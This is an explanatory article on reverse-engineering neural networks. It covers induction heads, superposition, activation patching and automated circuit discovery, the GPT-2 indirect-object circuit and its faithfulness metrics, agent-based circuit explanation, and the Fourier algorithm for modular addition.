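# Which algorithms learned by neural networks can be reverse-engineered

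## What does it mean to reverse-engineer a trained network?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of machine learning, try to recover the procedure a trained neural network uses to do a task by examining the network's internals. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations, fixed by numbers called weights. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them many thousands of times to bring the outputs closer to the correct ones. Engineers choose the network's layout and its data, but nobody writes the procedure. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the field's ambition as a complete specification of what a network computes, potentially as explicit as pseudocode.

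A researcher can inspect and change every weight in a trained network, run it on any input, and still be unable to say how it adds two numbers. The usual comparison is to having a compiled program without its source code. A compiler turns source code, which has named variables and recognisable steps, into a binary, a long series of machine instructions without the names. Recovering the logic takes skilled work, even though nothing in the binary is secret. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Chris Olah compares a network's weights to the program's instructions, and its activations, the numbers it computes for a particular input, to the contents of memory. A weight that connects two activations can't be understood without knowing what those activations represent, just as the line y = x + 5 can't be understood without knowing what x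 and y stand for.

The comparison with software fails in one respect, because a person wrote the software's source code. A trained network may have learned no such orderly algorithm, or it may have learned one that nobody would have guessed. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) mentions a small network that did modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock face) by a Fourier method, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

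### The parts of a network

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A table called the embedding turns each token into a vector, and in simple designs a second table adds a vector for the token's position. The result is the initial state of the residual stream, a vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, another table converts the vector into logits, one score for each possible next token, and the network turns those scores into probabilities. Because the layers only add to the residual stream, a researcher can split the final vector into the contributions of separate parts of the network. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its method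 on this fact.

An attention head moves information from one position to another. At each position it multiplies the residual-stream vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The queries and keys determine where the information comes from. The dot product of the query at position i with the key at position j gives a score, qᵢ · kⱼ, and the head converts the scores into shares Aᵢⱼ that add up to one. Position i "attends" to the positions with large shares, which in a language model can only be itself and earlier positions. The values determine what information the head moves. The head forms their weighted sum, Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ, multiplies it by a fourth matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at position i.

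MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons) sit between the attention layers and process each position separately. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, passes it through a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, back to the stream. MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's weights. Elhage and colleagues studied networks without MLP layers because they had made much less progress in understanding those layers.

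A recurrent network processes its input one item at a time, and its only memory is a vector of fixed size, the hidden state, which it carries from each step to the next. *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published in January 2026, includes some very simple recurrent networks. At each step, the new hidden state is h′ = ReLU(Uh + wx), where h is the old hidden state, x is the next number in the input, and U and w are weights that stay the same at every step. Another matrix turns the final hidden state into logits.

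### Features, circuits and superposition

A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, often as a direction in its activations. The further the activation vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. Researchers have not agreed on a more precise definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) settled for properties that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, and admitted that this is slightly circular. They decided against calling any function of the input a feature because an arbitrary blend of "cat" and "car" would then qualify. Restricting the word to properties that people understand would exclude, say, a chemical regularity that a network had found but no chemist had named.

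A circuit is the subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out one behaviour. The idea comes from work on image classifiers by Olah and others, who argued in *Zoom In* (2020) that one can find meaningful algorithms in the connections between neurons.

Circuits are harder to read because many neurons stand for more than one feature. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

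*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three colours stored in two dimensions. Red is at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2), so the three arrows are 120 degrees apart. The readout for each colour is the dot product of the stored vector with that colour's arrow, with negative results set to zero. Pure red gives 1 for red and −1/2, hence zero, for each of the others. Red and green together give 1/2 each and zero for blue, so the readout identifies the right colours but halves their strengths. The scheme fails when all three colours are present. For example, a salmon made of full red with two-thirds green and two-thirds blue has the same stored vector as a dark red of strength one-third.

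Superposition therefore helps only when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are present at once. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained a small network to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network represented the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so larger spaces can hold far more features. Superposition makes reverse engineering harder because individual neurons, the obvious units to study, may each represent a mixture of features.

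### A complete small circuit

The induction head is a good first example because it needs no MLP neurons and every step is visible. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and the word "Aunt" appears again some lines later. A reader expects "Sally" next. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) uses this example. The general pattern is A B … A, to be continued with B. Say the first "Aunt" is at position 5, "Sally" at position 6 and the second "Aunt" at position 20.

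In the first layer, a head's queries and keys depend on position and match so that every position attends to the one just before it. The head's values carry the identity of the token there. After this layer, the vector at position 6 encodes, in different directions, that the current token is "Sally" and that the previous token was "Aunt". The vectors at the other positions encode the same kind of information about their own current and previous tokens.

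A head in the second layer uses those records. At position 20, it computes its query from the current token, "Aunt". It computes the key at each position from the record of the preceding token, so the query matches the key at position 6, where the recorded token is "Aunt", and the head attends there. The value at position 6 carries the token at that position, "Sally", and the head's output at position 20 raises the logit for "Sally". If the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to a marker at the start of the text and contributes almost nothing.

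One layer would not be enough, because before any head has acted, the vectors for "Sally" at position 6 and "Aunt" at position 20 share no information, so no query from one could pick out a key from the other. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues found induction heads in attention-only transformers with two layers but not in those with one. Their one-layer networks relied on a cruder method, a large table of statistics in which an earlier token A raises the chance that C follows B. The induction rule applies whatever A and B are, so it deserves to be called an algorithm.

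They tested this in two ways. First, they fed the two-layer network a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, so that knowing which words usually follow which was no help. The heads attended where the theory predicted. Second, they multiplied out the weights. If the second head matches and copies as described, the matrices that govern its matching and copying should both tend to send each token to itself, and such matrices have mostly positive eigenvalues. For every induction head, both matrices scored at the positive extreme. They considered the eigenvalue test strong evidence but not proof.

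In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) later got even clearer results from a two-layer network with one head per layer and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. When they rewrote its weight matrices in terms of tokens and positions, a single diagonal stripe dominated each one. The stripes linked each position to the previous position, each token to the matching record, and each retrieved token to the same token in the output. They proved that training a simplified version of the network could change only 19 independent quantities. Three grew large, one for each link, and a network that could learn only those three trained in almost the same way.

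### Three grades of success

Understanding how a network performs a task can mean at least three things, and published results differ considerably in which they achieve.

In the most modest sense, reverse-engineering a network means knowing which heads, neurons or directions a behaviour depends on. Researchers establish this mostly by intervening on the network. For example, *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports that cutting the direct path from the first-layer heads to the output lowered accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.98%. Those heads therefore matter because of what they pass to the second layer, as the induction account requires.

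Work on large networks often gets no further than locating the relevant components. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) searched 34 transformers for induction heads. Tracing the weights of large networks was too hard, so the team identified the heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. Nanda, a co-author, told the podcast AXRP in 2023 that the heads had turned up in every transformer the team had looked at, up to about 13 billion parameters. The paper's bolder hypothesis was that induction heads account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text. In small attention-only networks, removing the heads showed this. In large ones, the evidence was mainly correlational, such as the heads and the ability appearing at the same moment in training.

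A stronger result describes what the parts compute, precisely enough to predict behaviour that nobody has yet observed. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding similarly, as using knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict what it will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. The random-token test is one such prediction. Elhage and colleagues made another when they derived a class of mistakes from the structure of one-layer transformers. If a single head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because it handles the two choices separately. They often found such errors.

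A description of a network can be exact but too large to use. In the same one-layer networks, they could express every weight as an effect of tokens on tokens, but with a vocabulary of about 50,000, a single head's copying table has about 2.5 billion entries. They compared this to knowing the weights of a giant linear regression, where the algorithm is fully understood but there are too many weights for anyone to keep in mind.

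The most demanding grade is to account for the network's accuracy from its weights. People usually measure accuracy by running the network on many examples, but ARC asks for an estimate derived from the network's structure. In its smallest worked case, a recurrent network with 10 parameters receives two numbers and must pick the second-largest, which here is just the smaller one. The researchers proved that the difference between the network's two logits always has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with positive coefficients that change from one wedge of the input plane to the next. In most wedges, the network answers correctly as long as the appropriate coefficient is larger. In two of them, the coefficients have to be almost equal, and they agree to within about one part in 2,048. Errors can therefore occur only in thin slivers beside the line x₀ = x₁. These slivers cover about one input in 13,000,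 which is very close to the error rate ARC measured.

ARC worked out what several neurons compute in a related 432-parameter network, which has to find the second-largest of ten numbers, but could not use this to estimate the network's accuracy adequately. Good descriptions of a network's parts are not enough by themselves to produce such an estimate, and researchers disagree about whether an explanation has to provide one.

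### Why algorithmic tasks became the testing ground

An algorithmic task is one whose correct output follows from the input by an exact rule, such as sorting a list or adding two numbers. In a 2022 list of open problems for the field, Neel Nanda argued for studying networks trained on such tasks. These networks are tiny, and each learns one task, whereas a language model has to learn everything about language at once. The researcher also knows the right answer for every input, and often the best way of reaching it. All this makes it easier to check an explanation, and easier to check the methods used to check explanations, since researchers can try them where the truth is already known.

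Beyond practice, Nanda also recommended using such networks to study puzzling phenomena in large models. He advised building the smallest network that shows the phenomenon, taking it apart, and then checking whether the lesson holds elsewhere. His example was his own work on modular addition, which used a one-layer transformer to study why some networks first memorise their training examples and only much later learn the general rule. He suggested Othello-GPT, a network trained on moves from the board game Othello, as a harder case that still looked tractable.

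Overall, however, he wrote that algorithmic problems excited him less than some of the other kinds on his list. He thought them a good place to start and to practise, but he considered it hard to build a toy network that captures something true of a real one, and he guessed that none of the Fourier machinery from modular addition would carry over to other problems. ARC gives a reason to study small networks that doesn't depend on the methods carrying over. Large language models can easily do the tasks in its collection, so anyone who hopes to understand a language model completely must first be able to explain networks of a few hundred parameters.

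## How do researchers find the parts behind a behaviour and test them?

Researchers can start investigating an algorithmic task by guessing how a transformer might do it. RASP, a small programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021, is useful for this because its operations match a transformer's. For each position, some operations select a set of positions and average a value over them, as an attention head does. Others compute something at each position separately, as an MLP layer does.

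Suppose the task is to report, at every position in a string, what fraction of the characters so far are the letter x. For the string c, x, a, the correct outputs are 0, 1/2 and 1/3. A RASP program can mark each x with 1 and every other character with 0, then average the marks up to and including the current position. One MLP layer for the marking, followed by one attention head for the averaging, would therefore be enough. Writing the program gives the researcher something specific to look for, but the trained network may have learned another method.

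### Reading a network without changing it

The weights are the most direct evidence. A researcher can multiply a head's matrices together, as with induction heads, and check whether the head would copy any token it attended to. The result doesn't show whether the head attends to anything relevant on real inputs, or whether later parts use its output.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations to test whether they contain a particular piece of information. In the example, the researcher would collect the vector at each position after the first MLP layer, label it by whether the character there is an x, and train the probe to predict the label. If the probe does well on new strings, the vectors contain the information in a form that a simple classifier can use.

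Even when a probe can read information from the vectors, the network may never use it. A second probe on the same vectors could probably tell a from c, because the embedding gives each letter its own vector, but no correct output depends on that difference. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent either, since the network may store it in a form the probe can't read.

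The logit lens shows a network's intermediate predictions by applying its final table, which produces the logits, to the residual stream after an earlier layer. Doing this layer by layer shows roughly where the right answer becomes the top prediction. The lens misses information that the network has not yet turned into a prediction, such as a record of where in the sentence a name occurred. It can also make components look more important than they are. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) found components of a Llama-3-8B circuit for adding three numbers that looked important through the logit lens but had little effect when intervened on.

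### Activation patching

To find out what the network uses, researchers change an activation and see what happens to the output. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the standard procedure as three runs:

1. Run the network on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
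3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the saved clean one.

The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". The score for the component is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

If the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, the score is (1 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. Patching the component restored half of the lost preference for "Paris". A score of 0 means patching restored none of that preference, and a score of 1 means it restored all of it. Scores for different components don't have to add up to 1, because components depend on one another.

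The pair of prompts determines what the experiment can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of patching into the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from its Italian translation locates the parts that track the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that track the landmark. Neither experiment can find anything that works the same way on both of its prompts, including whatever determines that the answer should be a place.

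Patching in only one direction can also miss parts of a circuit. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the behaviour needs it. Suppose a component C needs correct information from both A and B. Restoring A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted, but corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. If correct information from either one is enough, restoring one brings the behaviour back, and corrupting one does no harm because the other still supplies the information.

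Some earlier work corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the embeddings of the key words. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in a similar word. In GPT-2 XL, the well-known concentration of factual recall in certain MLP layers appeared two to five times stronger with noise than with swapping. They recommend swapping because noise can give later layers inputs unlike any they receive in normal use. They also prefer measuring logit differences to measuring probabilities, because probabilities can fail to reveal components that make the right answer less likely.

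### Ablation, paths and automatic search

In ablation, researchers remove a component's contribution to see what stops working. The simplest version sets the activation to zero, but zero may be an unusual value for that component, and later parts may rely on its average output. Mean ablation substitutes the average over a set of inputs, which removes only what varies across those inputs. Resampled ablation substitutes the value from another input, so the component always has a value it takes in practice. This is the same operation as copying corrupted activations into a clean run.

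All of these methods change the input to every later part of the network. Path patching changes only what one component passes to another, such as what an early head contributes to a later head's queries. This lets researchers tell whether component A affects the output through component B, or affects it directly while B only strengthens or weakens the signal. Ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases.

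GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, has about 32,000 connections, or edges, between its heads and MLP layers, so testing them by hand is slow. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates the search. ACDC starts at the output and works backwards. At each component, it replaces one incoming edge at a time with that edge's value from a run on a corrupted input, then measures how much further the output probabilities move from the full network's. If the change is below a threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the edge, and the edges left at the end form the circuit.

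Researchers tested ACDC on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small continues with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand, and recovered all five types of component in the known circuit. On other tasks, the results depended heavily on the choice of corrupted prompts and performance measure, and in one case on the order in which the algorithm tried the edges. ACDC only finds the circuit, so people still have to work out what its parts do.

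ACDC needs a separate run of the network for each edge it tests. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from two forward passes and one backward pass, the computation that gives gradients. If L is the performance measure and e is the activation on an edge, the estimated change is

(e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e,

with the gradient taken at the clean activation. This treats the effect as a straight line, which it often isn't. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared the estimates with real patching on a small model that completes Python documentation. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were typically about twice too large. Even so, the method matched hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, probably because picking out the important edges requires only a rough ranking.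 They suggest using it first and then running ACDC on the edges that survive. Later versions, according to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), integrate gradients to get more faithful circuits.

### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known use of these methods on a language model. The researchers studied how GPT-2 small continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They generated such sentences from 15 templates. The model preferred the indirect object to the subject 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

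A simple rule solves the task: find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one left over. To test whether the model did something similar, the team worked backwards from the output with path patching. Their corrupted sentences used three unrelated names, which kept the grammar but removed the repetition. The circuit they found contained 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, grouped into seven classes.

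Path patching showed that three heads in the last few layers directly raised the logit for "Mary". These *name mover heads* act at the final position, attend to the indirect object with an average weight of 0.59, and copy the name they attend to. To test the copying, the team passed the vectors for various names through each head's value and output matrices and on to the logits. The original name was among the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two *negative name mover heads* lower the logit of the name they attend to. The team guessed that they might help the model hedge against confident mistakes.

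The next step was to find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". Path patching into their queries identified four *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject), which attend to the second "John" and write information that makes the name movers attend less to the first one. This information includes the name and its position in the sentence, and the position matters more.

The position comes from heads that act at the second "John". *Duplicate token heads* attend directly to the first "John". *Induction heads*, working with *previous token heads*, attend to the word just after it. In the standard account, induction heads predict the next word by copying. Here their output instead indicates where the earlier name is. This surprised the team, who did not work out how it happens.

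The team found the seventh class by accident. To check for missed copies, they removed all three name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had taken over. The team selected eight of these *backup name mover heads*. When the regular name movers are intact, only four of the eight behave much like them. This backup behaviour may result from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network.

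The team tested the circuit against three criteria. F(M) is the full model's average logit difference, and F(C) is the circuit's average logit difference when every other head's output is replaced by its average on the three-name sentences.

- *Faithfulness* requires F(C) to be close to F(M). The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference.
- *Completeness* requires the two to stay close after the same set of heads K is removed from both, whatever K is. If the circuit lacks a backup that the model has, some choice of K will expose it. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps. A search for the worst case found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference.
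- *Minimality* requires every head to matter, at least once some set of other heads is gone. Each changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the original value.

The circuit therefore failed the hardest completeness test. Faithfulness alone is too weak a measure, because an incomplete circuit can score well on it. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, lower than the full circuit's, but removing parts at random easily showed that it was incomplete.

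If the model finds the subject by looking for a repeated name, as the explanation claims, then repeating the indirect object as well should confuse it. When the team added a sentence that mentioned the indirect object again, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated the subject instead, the figure fell to 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors.

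By the three grades in the previous section, the study located the attention heads and described most of their roles well enough to make a successful new prediction. It didn't use the model's weights to account for its accuracy. It also left out the MLP layers, although removing every MLP layer after the first destroyed the behaviour.

### How much the scores depend on the method

Later researchers used the same circuit to test the methods. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the names and patched one head at a time, they found only one of the three name movers and neither of two duplicate token heads. When they used noise instead of swapped names, some measures made a duplicate token head appear to harm performance, although it helps. Everything they detected was in the published circuit, but they missed much of it. They concluded that finding the full circuit had required path patching and a lot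 of manual inspection.

The 87% figure depends heavily on how the circuit is tested. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) kept the circuit fixed and changed how they measured it. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated connections at the token positions the circuit specified, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit gave the right name a larger advantage than the full model does. Ablating at every position lowered the scores, and some combinations of choices gave scores below zero. Averaging the percentages for individual sentences, rather than calculating one percentage from the averages, raised the result substantially.

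Scores for individual sentences also varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many of the sentences, which is a serious defect in something meant to describe an algorithm.

Some of this disagreement arises because different ablations test different things. Mean ablation over sentences that all call for a name preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the circuit must also include the parts that produce it. Miller and colleagues conclude that a circuit can be the best one only relative to a set of prompts, an ablation and a measure, so a faithfulness score means little without those details.

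### Testing a whole hypothesis

A faithfulness score tests whether the right parts are in the circuit, but not whether the researcher has described them correctly. Researchers can test the description with an interchange intervention, a method that Geiger and colleagues developed. They replace a component's activation on one input with its activation on another, then compare the network's output with the output the proposed algorithm predicts.

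For example, a researcher might hypothesise that a network computes a + b + c by first adding a and b and storing the sum in a particular place. To test this, the researcher runs the network on 3 + 5 + 1, saves the activation at that place, and inserts it into a run on 1 + 2 + 4. If the hypothesis is correct, this changes the stored sum from 3 to 8, and the network should answer 12. Since 12 is correct for neither input, getting the predicted answer consistently over many pairs of inputs is strong evidence for the hypothesis.

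Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, applies the idea to a complete explanation. An explanation of what each part computes implies that certain inputs are interchangeable for that part. In the letter-counting example, if the first MLP layer only marks whether a character is an x, replacing its output for an a with its output for a c should not affect performance. Causal scrubbing makes all such replacements at once, choosing randomly among the interchangeable inputs, and substitutes arbitrary values wherever the explanation implies that the value doesn't matter. A drop in performance means the explanation has left something out, but if performance holds, a different explanation might still have passed the same test. The full method treats every path from input to output separately, and as Miller and colleagues point out, the number of paths grows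 exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the method impractical.

### Scoring methods where the answer is known

Circuits that researchers found by hand are a poor standard for judging a circuit-finding method, because they may be wrong or incomplete. Tracr, a tool that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, avoids this problem. It compiles programs written in the RASP language into transformer weights without any training, so researchers know exactly which algorithm the network uses.

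Even here, the correct circuit depended on the ablation. When Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two compiled programs, one of them the letter-counting task, it did badly with resampled ablation but recovered both circuits perfectly with zero ablation. Miller and colleagues traced the discrepancy in the letter-counting network to an edge that carries only information about position. That information is the same for every string, so resampling replaces it with an identical copy and the edge seems useless, whereas setting it to zero destroys it and the edge seems essential. After they redefined the correct circuits to fit resampled ablation, ACDC and two rival methods all recovered them perfectly.

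Compiled weights look very different from trained ones. InterpBench, a collection of networks by Gupta and colleagues, addresses this by training transformers to imitate compiled ones. The training uses interchange interventions to make each part play its intended role, and it penalises any contribution from parts outside the intended circuit. The resulting networks have realistic weights and a known circuit.

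The broadest comparison of methods is *MIB*, a benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025). It covers indirect object identification, addition and subtraction, and two kinds of multiple-choice question, in models from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Each method has to supply circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the network's edges upwards. The benchmark computes how much of the full network's logit difference each circuit recovers and plots the result against circuit size. An empty circuit scores 0 and an exact match scores 1.

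Two scores come from this curve. The area under it is larger for circuits that do the task well, and the area between the curve and the line at 1 grows as a circuit departs from the full network in either direction. The two scores can conflict, because a circuit that leaves out the negative name movers will do the task better than the full network but match its behaviour less closely. Methods based on attribution patching and methods that learn which edges to keep did best overall. In a separate test of methods for locating a given variable in the activations, features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the network's own neurons.

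*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an open competition on the benchmark. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the average distance from the full network's behaviour was 0.75 for randomly chosen circuits and 0.02 or 0.03 for circuits found by the best methods. Averaging the scores of several methods produced circuits that did the task better. Discarding edges whose estimated effect changed sign between data samples helped keep distances low.

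The benchmark also includes a network trained to have a known circuit for the same task. On that network, the main attribution methods scored between 0.71 and 0.81 at ranking the true edges above the others, where 1 is perfect and random guessing scored 0.44. A method can therefore reproduce a network's behaviour almost exactly, as in the results above, and still be wrong about a fair number of its connections.

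### Agents that explain and find circuits

Researchers have also handed parts of this work to AI agents. Khan and colleagues tested whether language models could explain a circuit that someone else had already located. They used 84 InterpBench networks with 163 components in total, and could read each component's role from the original RASP programs. Their agent observes a component, proposes what it does, writes code to test the proposal by intervening, and tries again if the test fails. They ran it with four language models.

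| Language model | Right type of component | Right description of the task | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 25% | 62% |

There were only five types of component, and always guessing the most common type would have been right 44% of the time. The models did worse at describing the components in free text, where the best averaged 0.59 out of 1. On a sample of components, the three stronger models nearly always based their hypotheses on what they had observed, but they had trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest experiments but often couldn't get its code to run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote reliable code, but its experiments were less probing.

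The task descriptions are weak evidence that an agent understood the mechanism. Without the testing stage, Gemini 3.1 Pro still described 69% of tasks correctly, because the example inputs and outputs reveal a lot about the task. Claude Code, a general coding agent without the prescribed steps, intervened on the network in only 15 of 31 cases, and in four it never loaded the network.

Khan and colleagues also tried their agent on the Llama-3-8B addition circuit, which has ten components. Human judges rated eight explanations correct for Claude Sonnet 4.6, six for GPT-5.4 and one for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini often took logit-lens signals as proof that a component mattered.

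Agents' training data may also include published accounts of famous circuits. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a reply in which GPT-5 describes the indirect object circuit, including the head numbers, and attributes it to published work. The reply credits the wrong organisation and gets a mechanism slightly wrong. It describes the S-inhibition heads as suppressing the subject's logit directly, but they redirect the name movers' attention. An examiner who compared the reply with the published account might still give it high marks, so Khan and colleagues excluded the task from their benchmark.

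To find circuits in GPT-2 small, Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, used reinforcement learning to train an agent to remove edges from the model, rewarding the agent for small circuits that kept the output probabilities close to the full model's. Khadka trained the agent on twelve behaviours in three families, then tested it on seven new ones. Without further training, it recovered 42 of the 44 components that earlier researchers had named for six of the new behaviours. After brief extra training on each behaviour, its circuits scored between 0.89 and 0.995 for faithfulness, where 1 is an exact match.

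The agent doesn't yet beat an ordinary search such as ACDC, which found smaller circuits for nine of ten behaviours at a similar level of faithfulness. For indirect object identification, ACDC's circuit had 211 edges and the agent's had 1,123, though ACDC took about 11,900 runs of the model and the agent took 2,500. The agent's figure excludes roughly 600,000 runs of initial training. Training it further on a new behaviour takes about 40,000 more, which is more than ACDC needed for any of the behaviours. The agent also starts from 3,000 edges already selected by attribution patching. Khadka had to exclude induction because a faithful circuit for it in GPT-2 small required about 16,000 candidate edges.

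## How do small networks do modular arithmetic?

In modular addition, sums wrap round at a fixed number called the modulus, so on a 12-hour clock 10 + 3 = 1. Small networks trained on this task are among the best-understood cases in mechanistic interpretability. Researchers began studying them because of a puzzling training result. In 2022, Power and colleagues reported that small transformers trained on arithmetic tables could get all their training examples right while failing on the rest of the table, then start getting the rest right after much more training. They called this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

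*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reverse-engineers a one-layer transformer trained to compute a + b mod 113. The network has four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It reads three tokens (a, b and an equals sign) and gives its answer at the equals sign. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs. It soon memorised those, but its accuracy on the rest stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when it rose to nearly 100%.

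### Addition as rotation

The trained network places the numbers on circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, so counting from 0 to 113 goes round the circle k times. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. The wrapping needs no extra step, because 113w is a whole number of turns and 130 lands on the same point as 17. The algorithm has three steps:

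1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. The output weights score every candidate answer c by cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc), and add up the scores from several frequencies.

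Only the second step has to multiply two quantities that depend on the input. In the third step, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants for each c, so ordinary weights can supply them. Each frequency adds its maximum of 1 to the score when c equals a + b mod 113.

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For example, a = 50 and b = 80 sum to 130, which is 17 mod 113. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer and three wrong ones score as follows (entries are rounded).

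| Frequency | c = 17 | c = 18 | c = 25 | c = 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

With frequency 14 alone, 25 would score 0.998, almost as much as 17. Numbers that are eight apart sit at nearly the same point on that circle, because 8 × 14 = 112, one step short of a full turn. At frequency 35 they are nearly opposite, which cancels the advantage. With all five frequencies, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 33 and 1, at 2.59, so 17 leads by 2.41 instead of about 0.002. A network could in principle get every answer right with a single frequency, but a little noise would cause errors.

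### Evidence from the weights and from ablation

A Fourier transform rewrites any list of 113 values as a sum of waves, with 56 possible frequencies. Nanda and colleagues applied it to the network's embedding table and found that only six frequencies had appreciable strength, and that the later layers used five of them. Attention scores, neuron activations and logits were also periodic.

Periodicity only suggests the algorithm, so the team looked for the trigonometric identities. The matrix that maps neuron activations to logits is almost exactly a combination of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, with a remainder under 0.55% of its size. Each pattern is paired with one direction in the neurons' activations. Along the direction for cos(wc) at frequency 14, the activations came to 44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb), very close to the equal coefficients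 that the identity for cos(w(a+b)) requires. Across the ten directions, the matching cosine or sine of w(a+b) explained between 93% and 98% of the variance.

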